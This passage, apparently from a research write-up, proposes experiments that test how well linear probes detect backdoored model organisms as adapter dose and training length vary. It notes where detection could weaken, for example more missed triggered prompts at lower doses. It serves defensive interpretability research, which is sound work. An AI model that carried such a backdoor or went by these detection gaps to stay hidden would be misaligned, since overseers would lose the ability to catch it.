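Wang and colleagues audited the successful merged models together with the others, so their audits don't show how detection varies with q. A rough calculation shows how it might. For small weight changes, the shift in activations should be roughly proportional to q. If the prompts to be separated were indistinguishable before training, and their scores keep the same spread, the gap d between them is also proportional to q. Starting from a gap of 4 gives these values.

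| q | Gap, d | AUROC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.988 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.955 | 53% |

On these assumptions, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 would raise the share of missed prompts from 5% to 19%, while the behaviour rate might not change. AUROC would fall by only 0.01. Real networks aren't linear, so the gap could follow a different curve, but measuring it would take little compute because one trained adapter provides as many doses as a researcher wants to test.

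Scaling an adapter differs from stopping training early, though. Merging follows a straight line between the two sets of weights, while training can change direction, as *An Emergent Mirage* found in its rank-1 adapters. A model merged at q = 0.5 may therefore differ from every checkpoint in the training run. A probe's direction may also be more stable across merges than across checkpoints, because every merge scales the same weight change.

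### Dose sweeps with the behaviour at its ceiling

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the amount of training from that of the behaviour rate is to keep training a model after it already misbehaves every time, and fit a linear probe at each stage. Any further change in detection then can't come from the behaviour becoming more frequent. Two of the backdoor studies come close to this design. Parekh's linear probe was perfect at every poison rate, but it may have detected only the trigger. In Keenan and colleagues' Gemma model, detection kept improving after the behaviour rate had levelled off, but the detectors were not linear probes.

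A better experiment would start with a backdoor, because a trigger gives clear positive and negative prompts, and would save checkpoints well beyond the point where the behaviour levels off. The spacing of the checkpoints matters. Let m be the log-odds that a triggered prompt produces the behaviour, and suppose that gradient descent acts directly on m with the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Each step raises m by an amount proportional to

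1/(1 + e^m)

which is the probability that the model does not misbehave. As m grows, the steps shrink. For large m, e^m increases in proportion to the number of steps, so each doubling of the training adds only about 0.69 to m. Going from a 99% behaviour rate to 99.9% takes about ten times as much training.

Real training changes m through weights that many prompts share, so it won't follow this curve exactly. But a sweep that adds only a few hundred steps after the ceiling could easily miss an effect. Checkpoints that double from 1,000 to 64,000 steps, for example, would be more likely to detect it. The experiment should report m as well as the behaviour rate, since m can keep rising after the rate reaches its ceiling. Even 300 harmful answers out of 300 show only that the true rate is probably above 99%.

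At each checkpoint, the researchers would need to run the same prompts and fit probes at the same layers. Refitting the probe each time would show how well any single direction separates triggered prompts from clean ones, while reusing a probe from an early checkpoint would show whether the original direction still works. Anthropic's one-question probe would also be useful, because fitting it requires no knowledge of the trigger. The trigger should depend on a combination of features, like the sleeper agent's year and topic, so that a probe can't separate the prompts using a single token.

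AUROC would probably be close to 1.0 throughout, so the study should report the gap d. With 500 prompts in each group, a d of 4 has a standard error of about 0.11, so an increase to 4.5 would be visible. The study should also report the distance between the group means and the spread within each group, since a change in either can raise d.

A second series of models, trained for just as long on the same prompts with harmless answers, would show how much of the change comes from training in general. Each series would need several random seeds. Otherwise one unusual run could look like an effect of the amount of training, especially if the checkpoints being compared all come from that run.

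If d kept rising with m after the behaviour rate had levelled off, heavily trained organisms would be an easier test than lightly trained ones that behave the same way. If d stayed flat after that point, one strongly trained model would be enough to estimate how well the probe works there. A fall in d would be the most worrying result, because a probe could look reliable on a new organism and then get worse as a developer continued training.

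Repeating the sweep with SFT, DPO, integrated training and distillation would connect it to the Lottery. Szablewski and colleagues matched the behaviour rate for each quirk at a single level, and suggest training each quirk at several. If linear probes were fitted at every level, and training also continued after the behaviour rate reached its ceiling, the same set of models could show how much of a difference in detection comes from the behaviour rate, the amount of training and the training method.
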